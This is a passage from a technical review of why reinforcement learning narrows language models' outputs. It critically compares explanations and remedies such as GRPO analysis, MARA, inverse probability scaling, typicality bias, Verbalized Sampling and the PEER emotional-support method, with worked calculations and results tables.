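Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that GRPO reinforces the first good solution it finds because it implicitly minimises reverse KL. But in their derivation, GRPO corresponds to a target proportional to exp(r/α) as α approaches zero, and they note that this target shrinks to a single point, the response with the highest reward. A policy that matched this target would have no variety, whichever divergence it minimised. The derivation therefore supports GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation at least as well as the one based on reverse KL.

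Their method, DMPO, adds a second loss to GRPO. It gives each response in a group a target share proportional to exp(r/α). The loss is the mean squared difference between these targets and the responses' actual shares of the group's probability under the policy, adjusted for length. Li and colleagues present this loss as an approximation to forward KL, but squared error, unlike forward KL, is symmetric. They also replaced the single-point target with a much flatter one. α worked best between 0.8 and 1.2, and rewards ran from 0 to about 1.1, so at an α of 1, a response with the highest reward has only about three times the target share of one with zero reward.

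The researchers tested DMPO on optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through a set of cities, and scored each solution against a conventional solver's. DMPO scored 43.9% on text problems and 43.1% on problems with images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. These scores measure the quality of solutions, not their variety. DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's during training, which the researchers interpret as confident reasoning. When they replaced squared error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a compromise between forward and reverse KL, the score on image problems was 38.6%, barely above GRPO's. The experiments don't establish that the direction of KL caused the improvement.

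Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also criticise reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, says they report that other divergences improved both pass@1 and pass@k. That result doesn't contradict the analysis of the target, since a forward KL penalty produces a less concentrated target than reverse KL at the same β.

Dymetman offers a third explanation, which applies when rewards are either 1 or 0. As β approaches zero, G approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference policy with invalid answers removed and valid ones kept in their original proportions. Dymetman argues that the collapse happens because the language model can't represent the filtered model. It can easily memorise one valid answer, but to reproduce all of them in the right proportions it must coordinate its choices across the whole text. When β is small,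 even a slight gain in validity outweighs any loss of variety, so training moves the model towards the memorised answer.

In Dymetman's demonstration, a policy writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if the first token matches the last. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the starting model produces a valid one 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses its third token based only on the second, so it can't represent the filtered model. It put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 at a β of 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at a β of 0.1.

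The limits of this policy explain why it fell from nine sequences to three, but not why it then fell to one. The policy could produce the valid sequences 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions by copying each token from the one before. The mixture of these closest to the starting model has a smaller KL penalty than any of the three alone, so it scores higher on the objective at every β above zero. The fall to one sequence must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman found a similar effect with a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. That policy still collapsed when training started with a very small β, but it collapsed much less when training continued from a solution at a moderate β.

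Dymetman recommends minimising forward KL towards the filtered model. In the demonstration, the policy with the lowest forward KL gave valid answers only 39% of the time, so it covered the valid answers mostly by also producing invalid ones. Using a larger β may be a better first step. If 10% of the reference policy's answers are valid, a β of about 0.23 is enough in theory to make 90% of the optimal policy's answers valid, and about 0.11 is enough for 99.9%. Developers often use values a hundred times smaller than these.

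The disagreement arises partly from considering different rewards. A reward model gives graded scores, so the target distribution is narrow when β is small, and even perfect training would produce a narrow range of responses. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the target is as varied as the reference policy's correct answers, and any further narrowing must come from the training process or the model's limits.

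### Training with no KL penalty

Without a KL penalty, as in Olmo 3's training, the best policy always gives the answer with the highest reward. If several answers tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them is equally good, and the mixture the model ends up with depends on how training proceeds.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simplified policy that chooses directly among a set of outcomes, such as final answers. Each outcome i has a score zᵢ, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, zᵢ rises at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where aᵢ is the outcome's reward minus the policy's average reward. The ratio of two outcomes therefore changes as

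d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The probabilities appear in this formula because training reinforces an outcome more often when the policy samples it more often. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 30% and a wrong answer 10%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. But A's score rises at a rate of 0.06 and B's at only 0.03. As A becomes more likely relative to B, the gap between these rates widens. The abstract describes the drift as linear in the difference between the rewards, but the theorem shows that it can occur even when the rewards are equal.

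The same formula shows that the claim of inevitable collapse is too strong. If every outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and exact training changes nothing. When some answers are wrong, the advantage of each correct answer equals the share of wrong ones, so the drift slows as accuracy improves. A KL penalty also changes the equation by adding terms to the gradient that pull the policy back towards the reference, although Sinha and colleagues write that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation.

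In one experiment, a grid had two destinations of equal reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the first almost every time, even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. A similar imbalance arises in language models when one answer can be phrased or derived in many more ways than another.

Real training estimates gradients from random samples, which makes collapse harder to avoid than it would be with exact gradients. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) analysed a policy that chooses among K options with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0. They prove that without a KL penalty and with small enough training steps, both GRPO and the simpler algorithm REINFORCE end up always choosing a single good option, with probability 1.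 Each time the policy samples and reinforces one good option, the others lose probability, so chance can decide which one remains. The proof shows that the odds against whichever option is currently most likely fall on average at every update and can settle only at zero.

Dang and colleagues prove that if REINFORCE with a KL penalty converges, the good options keep their original proportions, which agrees with the formula for G. Neither theorem covers how long training takes to reach its end state. That time may explain why the Olmo models, trained without a penalty, lost little variety on most tasks but a lot on GSM8K.

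Since reinforcement learning doesn't restore variety in either case, the starting model matters. Dang and colleagues averaged the weights of an early and a late checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, selecting among many attempts gave results 5% to 7% better with the averaged model than with the late checkpoint. GRPO also reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model.

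### MARA: equal probability for every good answer

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that follows from the formula for G. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) leaves the reward unchanged for any answer below a threshold τ. For each answer y at or above the threshold, it replaces the reward with

r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

Here z, the anchor, is the good answer that the reference policy considers most probable. The rarer a good answer is under the reference policy, the larger its bonus. Substituting the new reward into the formula for the best policy gives

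π_ref(y) · exp(r(z)/β) · π_ref(z)/π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

The result no longer depends on the answer y, so every answer above the threshold has the same probability. The changes to the reward can be tiny. If one correct answer is nine times as likely as another under the reference policy, the rarer answer needs a bonus of 0.22 when β is 0.1 and only 0.002 when β is 0.001.

MARA needs the reference policy's probability for each sampled response, which training with a KL penalty already computes. It also needs a reward threshold, which can be a constant when the reward is verifiable. With a reward model, the researchers used a high percentile of the rewards in each batch. They also chose the anchor from the batch, so it changes from step to step, whereas the anchor in the proof is fixed. Without a KL penalty, β is zero and the bonus disappears.

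In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1. The researchers repeated the training with several values of β and random seeds. With ordinary rewards, all but one run ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The formula for G predicts that the model would keep its original ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't explain a run that settled on 2. A likely cause is the random reinforcement that Dang and colleagues describe. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

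The second test is closer to ordinary use. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model on about 10,000 real chat prompts, then sampled ten responses to each prompt in a separate test set. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar algorithm that scores each response relative to the average of the others in its group.

| Model | Reward in training | Reward from a second reward model | EAD | Mean embedding distance | Distinct ideas in ten responses |
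|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA maintained quality well and scored best on the second reward model and on variety of wording, but it restored none of the lost embedding distance. The number of distinct ideas rose noticeably only in the forward KL version, and even that increase is uncertain because each figure has a standard error of about 0.25. The evidence that MARA makes the content of chat responses more varied is still weak.

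The third test used a model that generates candidate drug molecules. The researchers counted how many different molecules scored above a threshold within 10,000 evaluations. MARA found more than REINVENT, an established method, in nine of twelve combinations of task, threshold and setting. In the main comparison for one task, MARA found 6,834 molecules and REINVENT found 6,569. Most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs.

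Giving every good answer equal probability is also a questionable goal for long text, because MARA counts each string as a separate answer. If one idea has 1,000 acceptable phrasings and another has ten, a policy that gives all the phrasings equal probability expresses the first idea 100 times as often. The bonus can also become large. Two long responses may easily differ by 100 in log probability, and at a β of 0.01 the less probable one would gain a full point of reward. If the reward model wrongly scored some very strange text as good, the bonus would then push the policy towards it.

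### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues instead adjust for how often the policy currently produces an outcome. Inverse probability scaling (IPS) divides each outcome's reward by that probability, which cancels the factor pᵢ that gave common outcomes their lead. Training treats the divisor as a constant when it computes the gradient, and the score then changes as

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ · Σ rₖ

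This is zero when pᵢ = rᵢ/Σ rₖ, so the policy stops changing when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. An outcome's score falls if it is more common than that and rises if it is rarer. The researchers also prove that training converges to this point from any starting policy that gives every outcome some probability. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 end up at a ratio of 1.11 to 1, and equally good answers become equally common.

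The proof requires rewards that are never negative and not all zero. Making probability proportional to reward also requires a meaningful zero, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't have, because only the differences between its scores matter. Adding 10 to every score leaves those differences unchanged, but it turns rewards of 1.0 and 0.1 into 11.0 and 10.1, which changes the target ratio from 10:1 to nearly 1:1. Even with suitable rewards, many mediocre outcomes can together receive more probability than a few excellent ones. IPS is therefore best suited to tasks where wrong answers earn exactly zero.

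The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability as its share of the responses in the group. It divides the reward by that share, or by a minimum value ε if the share is smaller, and then calculates advantages as usual. In this hypothetical group of eight responses, two different answers are correct.

| Outcome | Responses | Reward | GRPO advantage | Scaled reward | IPS-GRPO advantage |
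|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer A | 5 | 1 | +0.38 | 1.6 | −0.32 |
| Correct answer B | 2 | 1 | +0.38 | 4.0 | +1.58 |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 0 | −2.65 | 0 | −1.58 |

GRPO reinforces A more than B overall because A appears more often. IPS-GRPO lowers the probability of A, even though A is correct, and raises that of B. It can raise B only while B still appears in the group, so it can't bring back an answer that the policy has stopped producing.

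On the grid with 35 paths to one destination and seven to the other, IPS-GRPO kept both destinations about equally common, but the policy still settled on a few paths to each. On a larger grid with several separate high-reward regions, GRPO went to only one. IPS-GRPO found them all and reduced the distance from the target distribution by nearly 90% in two dimensions and 29% in four.

The test with a language model used Gemma-3 4B and three kinds of puzzle, each with a known, finite set of valid answers. The model had to produce diagrams of cause and effect that fit some observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that fit a partial table of results. The figures are the share of valid answers that the trained models found through repeated sampling. FlowRL trains a policy to match a distribution based on reward.

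| Method | Cause and effect | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, and all three methods used a KL penalty. The measure counts valid answers found, so it doesn't show what proportion of responses were valid. The result on cause and effect is also the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε, and the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. Every run with groups of four scored 17.6%, hardly better than GRPO, because such a small group gives only a crude estimate of how common an answer is.

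IPS-GRPO also did well at generating molecules, finding 7,371 above the lower threshold in one task, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT. In a harder task, it found 1,478 and REINVENT found one. The study didn't compare it with ordinary GRPO, so part of the gain may come from using GRPO rather than from the reweighting. The results can't be compared with MARA's because the two studies used different target proteins and reward formulas.

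In practice, the method mainly needs a rule for deciding when two responses count as the same outcome. For puzzles and mathematics problems, a program can compare final answers, but free text provides no such rule. If all eight responses in a group are worded differently and so count as separate outcomes, each has a share of one eighth, and every reward goes up by the same factor. GRPO's normalisation removes that factor, leaving the same advantages as ordinary GRPO. To apply the idea to advice or conversation, developers need to measure how similar two responses are. Similarity-based penalties add such a measure to the reward.

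## What preference data add: a taste for familiar text

A reward model rarely gives two equally good answers the same score, and when β is small, a small difference in score becomes a large difference in probability. Some of these differences are systematic. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who judge responses tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and that training on their choices makes a model's responses more alike. They call this preference "typicality bias."

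### Measuring the bias

Zhang and colleagues model the learned reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the response's actual quality and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. The middle term measures familiarity, since a base model gives conventional wording a high probability. If α is positive, the more conventional of two equally good responses gets the higher reward.

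To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each response has separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that uses the difference in average log probability per token to predict which response in a pair was rated more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 with those from the GLM 4.5 base model, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. A response that was more typical by one standard deviation had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

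The values were slightly lower, 0.46 and 0.49, when all 28,283 pairs were used and correctness was adjusted for. In four other preference datasets, five base models assigned the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one 54% to 62% of the time.

These results show that judges tend to choose more typical responses, but not that they choose them because they are typical. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful. Zhang and colleagues attribute the bias to human psychology, citing research in which people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. But GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the four additional datasets, so the bias toward familiar text may not be limited to people.

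Skobelev and colleagues note that better reward modelling would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted judges' choices perfectly would reproduce it.

### How the bias sharpens the policy

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π_ref(y) · exp([r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)]/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

up to a constant. For two answers of equal quality, the last factor cancels, and the policy's ratio is the reference policy's ratio raised to the power 1 + α/β.

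Suppose a model is asked to name a colour, any colour is equally good, and the reference policy produces "blue" twice as often as "green". With α at 0.57 and β at 1, the best policy produces "blue" about three times as often as "green". With β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 and "blue" is about 104 times as likely. Typicality bias can therefore explain why equally good answers become less varied, since equal rewards would have left the ratio at two to one.

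The example uses one-word answers because the formula contains the log probability of the whole response, while Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token. For a response of 200 tokens, their estimate has to be divided by 200 before it goes into the formula. The exponent is then about 1.03 at a β of 0.1, which hardly sharpens the distribution, although it is still 3.9 at a β of 0.001.

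The bias may still matter for long responses. The HelpSteer estimate implies that one standard deviation of typicality adds about 0.35 points of reward, which multiplies a response's odds by 33 when β is 0.1. Suppose the reference policy writes conventional and strange stories equally often, and the conventional ones are one standard deviation more typical. The best policy would then write 33 conventional stories for every strange one, even if judges without this bias would rate both kinds equally.

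The effect on training is still a prediction, because Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on preferences with the bias removed keeps its responses more varied.

### Preference collapse

Reward models can reduce variety even if judges don't prefer familiar text. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) describe how training can turn a majority preference into a near-unanimous one. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the model practically ignores minority preferences.

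Suppose 60% of judges prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 1.5, so a well-fitted reward model scores A higher by log 1.5, or 0.405. If the reference policy gives the two answers equal probability, the best policy's odds of giving A over B are the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the odds stay at 1.5, and the policy gives A 60% of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other majorities.

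| Judges who prefer A | Policy's share of A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Setting β to 1 is not enough on its own, because the policy's probabilities also depend on those of the reference policy. If the reference policy gives B 90% of the time, the best policy at a β of 1 gives A only 14% of the time, even though most judges prefer A. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses with Llama-2-7B, one response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, since every extra token lowers the probability of a response.

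Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus of weight 1, so that the reference policy no longer affects the optimum. Any two responses then appear in the same proportions as the reward model predicts judges would choose them. In practice this sometimes produced nonsense, including one reply that repeated "thank" over and over. The researchers therefore kept a KL penalty for responses that are improbable under the reference policy and used the entropy bonus for the others.

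With this version, the gap between the model's preferences and the reward model's (measured by KL divergence) fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. But matching preferences more closely did not necessarily make the responses more varied. In the Llama runs at a β of 0.1, the responses' entropy was 0.82 to 0.90, compared with 0.92 for ordinary training.

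### What a single score hides

A 60% majority for answer A over answer B can arise in different ways. Everyone may find the answers nearly equal and choose A slightly more often, or 60% of people may strongly prefer A while 40% strongly prefer B, as they might on a question about religion or parenting. The fitted reward is 0.405 points higher for A in both cases. A policy that always gives A does little harm in the first case, but in the second it gives 40% of people the answer they like much less. Disagreement is common even on ordinary prompts. Xiao and colleagues cite rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects that trained models on human feedback.

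Jiang and colleagues collected human judgements that show how reward models handle such cases. The judgements cover 15 responses and ten pairs of responses for each of 50 prompts. The researchers compared them with scores from six leading reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models whose scores measured how predictable each response was to the model.

All three kinds of scorer correlated less with the average human rating on responses that people had rated about equally, and on responses that people disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, and that this leads training to overvalue one of them.

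Some of this fall is statistical. If only responses with similar human ratings remain, there is less variation for any score to predict, so the correlation drops even if the reward model is no less accurate. Average ratings are also less precise where people disagree. The results therefore don't show that reward models are especially bad at judging such answers. But a policy trained with a small β will favour whichever of two equally good answers the reward model scores higher, even if the difference is noise.

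### Similar answers from different models

A shared preference for familiar text could make different companies' models converge on the same answer, because their base models learn from much the same public text and so assign high probability to similar answers. Noise in a single reward model would not have this effect across companies.

Jiang and colleagues found that different models sometimes produce the same wording. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several identical phrases in descriptions of a phone case. For each prompt, the researchers also pooled 50 responses from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, these came from about eight models.

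Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this number is hard to interpret without a baseline. If each model's responses were most like one another, all 50 would come from one model. If similarity didn't depend on which model wrote a response, they would come from about 22. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody has measured what the number would be for 25 diverse writers.

They also repeated their count of time metaphors on the responses from the study by Jiang and colleagues, who had described two groups, one around rivers and the other around weaving. Of the responses from 43 of the models, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit.

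Typicality bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern is not evidence that the bias caused it. Jiang and colleagues don't identify a cause, but suggest shared training data or training on other models' output as possibilities.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

If training has made a model's responses to an ordinary request less varied, a different kind of request may restore some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues' method, Verbalized Sampling, prompts the model for five responses at once, each with a probability. The prompt can also limit these to unusual responses, such as those with a probability below 10%.

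Their theoretical argument assumes that a trained model always gives its most typical response to a prompt. It answers a request for a joke with the most typical joke, and a request for five jokes with the most typical list of five. Picking from that list at random makes each joke on it equally likely. If the list includes probabilities, picking according to them can come close to the base model's own distribution. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for all 50 US states. Averaged over ten trials, these probabilities had a KL divergence of only 0.12 from the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text.

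In the main experiments, ten models wrote poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt. Verbalized Sampling and its variants produced between 1.6 and 2.1 times as much variety, measured with embeddings, as ordinary prompting. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
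| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement for jokes, but asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

Response quality, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was broadly comparable to that of other prompts. The basic method lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models. Two variants, one that asks the model to think first and one that requests further batches in the same conversation, avoided this loss and improved quality in larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones.

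The extra variety was useful for generating training data. The researchers had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions each, then fine-tuned small models on them. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 32.8% without this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 37.5% with the best form of Verbalized Sampling.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports less benefit from the probabilities. It let a model give up to 100 answers to a simple question and measured how much of the range of valid answers the model covered.

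| Instruction | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, in the user's prompt | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| List with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Plain list, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

Zhang and colleagues' original prompt, in the last row, did worse for both models than asking for a plain list in the user's prompt. A model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them, which is probably enough for simple factual questions. Asking for probabilities seems more useful when the answers should also appear in realistic proportions, or in creative tasks, where a list can contain several versions of one idea.

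### Is the variety lost or hidden?

Zhang and colleagues also tested checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, and these tests give the most direct evidence on this question. On the poem task, the base model had a variety score of 45.4%. With ordinary prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which is 24% of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, the score stayed near 30% at each stage, and after DPO the model kept 67% of the base model's variety. DPO roughly halved the variety of responses to an ordinary request, but the model could still write much more varied poems when prompted with Verbalized Sampling.

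The Tülu result is hard to reconcile with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion, from the Olmo 3 checkpoints, that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone". The only change they tested at inference time, when the model is in use, was suppressing the Think model's written reasoning. They still asked for one answer at a time, so the failure of that change is little evidence about whether asking for several would work. They also found that training altered the model's weights, which is compatible with the Tülu result because weights can make a response unlikely under one prompt and leave it likely under another.

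Jiang and colleagues also tried to restore variety at inference time with min-p sampling, which discards tokens that are very improbable compared with the most likely one and so allows a higher temperature. This produced fewer near-duplicates, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They think the solution must include changes to training, partly because users should not have to choose special settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p did not increase variety in its own developers' human evaluations, so its failure here isn't evidence against other methods. They add that a company can reword prompts without involving users.

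Their own experiments suggest that rewording a request for a single answer has limits, though. They gave 15 models five reworded requests for metaphors on 12 topics, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. All five requests increased embedding-based variety. With the two strongest requests, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and the share of responses that fitted no clear idea roughly doubled. The researchers did not measure quality.

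The evidence so far suggests that much of the variety is hidden rather than lost, at least in poems from large models. The third of Tülu's variety that Verbalized Sampling did not recover could be a real loss, or partly bad poetry that the base model wrote and the trained model no longer does. A high variety score also doesn't show that the recovered poems are the kinds that training had made rare.

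Even if a model's full range of answers is only hidden, generating five answers to use one takes more time and computation, and anyone who asks in the ordinary way still gets the narrow set. Reinforcement learning also normally samples each group of responses with an ordinary prompt, so a rare answer may never appear in the group to be reinforced. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Verbalized Sampling could supply more varied responses during training, but they leave that to future work.

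## Penalising repeated replies in emotional-support training: PEER

PEER, a method for training emotional-support chatbots, lowers the reward of a reply that repeats the earlier conversation or resembles the other replies in its group. It relies on embedding similarity, whereas inverse probability scaling needs a rule for which responses count as the same answer. Yunxiao Wang, Meng Liu and colleagues published the first version in August 2025. Their revised versions include results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images as well as text.

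Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the language of emotionally supportive replies into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said. One template, a sequence of these tactics, matched 83% to 90% of language models' replies, and 60% to 83% in a held-out sample. Human replies varied more. People rate the models' replies as more empathic than human ones, and the researchers suggest that the template is the reason. If so, a reward model fitted to people's choices will favour the template, and reinforcement learning will strengthen it.

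### How PEER writes and scores a reply

The model receives a conversation between a seeker, who wants help, and a supporter, along with a photo of the seeker's face. Before replying, it writes three reasoning steps. In the first, it analyses the conversation and decides whether the current stage is exploring the problem, reassuring the seeker or suggesting action. In the second, it infers the seeker's emotional state from the photo and the last message. In the third, it picks a strategy that suits the stage, such as a question, a shared experience or a piece of advice. The prompt includes an instruction to keep the reply short and colloquial.

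In one published example, a seeker wanted to stop feeling burdened by life changes. The untrained Qwen3-VL wrote well over 100 words about courage, candles and lullabies. PEER's two-sentence reply acknowledged the feeling and offered to help plan a routine.

The reward model, UnifiReward, scores both the reasoning and the reply. To train it, Wang and colleagues paid annotators to mark each reasoning step as right or wrong and to compare two candidate replies. The annotators could prefer either reply, call them about equally good, or reject both. UnifiReward makes the same judgements in four rounds, one for each reasoning step and one for the reply, so it takes the reasoning into account when scoring the reply. Its rewards range from 0 to 3.

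UnifiReward is a fairly weak judge. It matched the annotators' four-way choice between replies on 54% of 574 test samples, compared with 52% for GPT-4o. It detected 55% of the faulty history analyses but only 22% of the faulty emotional inferences and 25% of the faulty strategy choices. Rewriting the training dialogues to fit different personalities raised its reply accuracy to 62%.

PEER first trains the policy with supervised fine-tuning, then with GRPO, using groups of four replies and a KL coefficient of 0. Without a KL penalty, only the reward can keep the policy producing good replies that UnifiReward scores slightly below the best.

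### Dividing the reward by redundancy

PEER divides the reward r of each reply by two factors:

r′ = r / [(1 + τ · h) · (1 + τ · g)]

Here h is the reply's embedding similarity to the conversation history, and g is its mean similarity to the other replies in the group. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the reply's length, so that a brief, fitting remark can recur with little penalty. Two constants, the threshold and the steepness, set the length around which τ rises and how abruptly it does so.

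The researchers used a steepness of 0.5 and a threshold of 5. If τ follows the usual logistic curve, it is 0.5 at a length of 5, 0.92 at 10 and 0.99 at 15. Nearly every two-sentence reply would then get the full penalty, whether length is measured in words or tokens.

Suppose τ is close to 1 and two replies each have a similarity of 0.4 to the history. The first is worth 3.0 points and has a mean similarity of 0.8 to the group. The second is worth 2.5 and has a mean similarity of 0.5.

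- First reply: 3.0 / (1.4 × 1.8) = 1.19
- Second reply: 2.5 / (1.4 × 1.5) = 1.19

The two replies tie because the first reply's greater similarity to the rest of the group exactly cancels its half-point lead in quality. If the second reply were any less similar to the others, it would score higher.

The same formula changes the result in the earlier example of the friend who lost her job. The similarities are again 0.8 between dinner replies and 0.3 between a dinner reply and the one on severance pay. There is no earlier conversation to repeat, and τ is 1 for all four replies in the table.

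| Response | Reward | Mean similarity to the other three | Adjusted reward | Advantage before | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook her dinner. | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.465 | +1.00 | +1.16 |
| Make an evening meal for your friend. | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.441 | +0.33 | −0.99 |
| Prepare supper so she can eat. | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.441 | +0.33 | −0.99 |
| Help her work out what severance pay she is owed. | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.462 | −1.67 | +0.83 |

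Training now reinforces the best dinner reply and the severance reply and suppresses the two that add nothing, as redundancy reweighting should. But the example also shows a side effect of τ. These replies are only three to ten words long, and "Cook her dinner" would escape most of its penalty under a logistic curve with the researchers' settings. The longer severance reply would receive nearly its full penalty and rank last again. PEER's replies are usually long enough for this not to matter, but a policy could in principle learn to avoid the penalty by writing three-word replies.

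The history factor can discourage repetition only when some replies in a group repeat the previous turn less than others. If all four repeat it to the same degree, dividing each reward by 1.4 leaves their advantages unchanged, because GRPO normalises rewards within each group.

### When a second kind of answer survives

A simplified case shows how much protection the group factor gives. Suppose a prompt has two kinds of reply, A with reward r_A and B with a lower reward r_B. Two replies have a similarity of 1 if they are the same kind and c if they are different kinds. The groups are large, τ is 1, there is no KL penalty, and both kinds are equally similar to the history.

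If A makes up a share p of the replies, the mean similarities are

A: p + (1 − p)c  B: (1 − p) + pc

When B has almost disappeared, p is close to 1, so A's mean similarity is close to 1 and B's is close to c. The adjusted rewards are then r_A/2 and r_B/(1 + c). Training brings B back only if B's is the larger, which means

r_B > r_A · (1 + c)/2

When the replies are unrelated (c = 0), training keeps B if it is worth more than half as much as A. When c is 0.8, B must be worth more than nine tenths as much as A. Ordinary training without a KL penalty would eventually eliminate B if it were worth even slightly less than A.

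If B is above the threshold, the two kinds settle at the shares that make their adjusted rewards equal. When c is 0 and B is worth 80% of A, a third of the replies are of kind B. When c is 0.8 and B is worth 95% of A, about a quarter are. If the two are equally good, they become equally common, whereas ordinary training would favour one by chance.

PEER uses small groups of four replies. When B is rare, a group that contains it usually has one B reply and three A replies. Each A reply's mean similarity to the other three is then (2 + c)/3, because one of those three is B. A's penalty is therefore smaller than it would be in a large group, and the reward B needs is higher.

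| Similarity between the two kinds (c) | Reward B needs, as a share of A's: large groups | Groups of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 93% |

A small group may also contain no B reply to reinforce. If 5% of the policy's replies are B, about 81% of groups of four will contain none.

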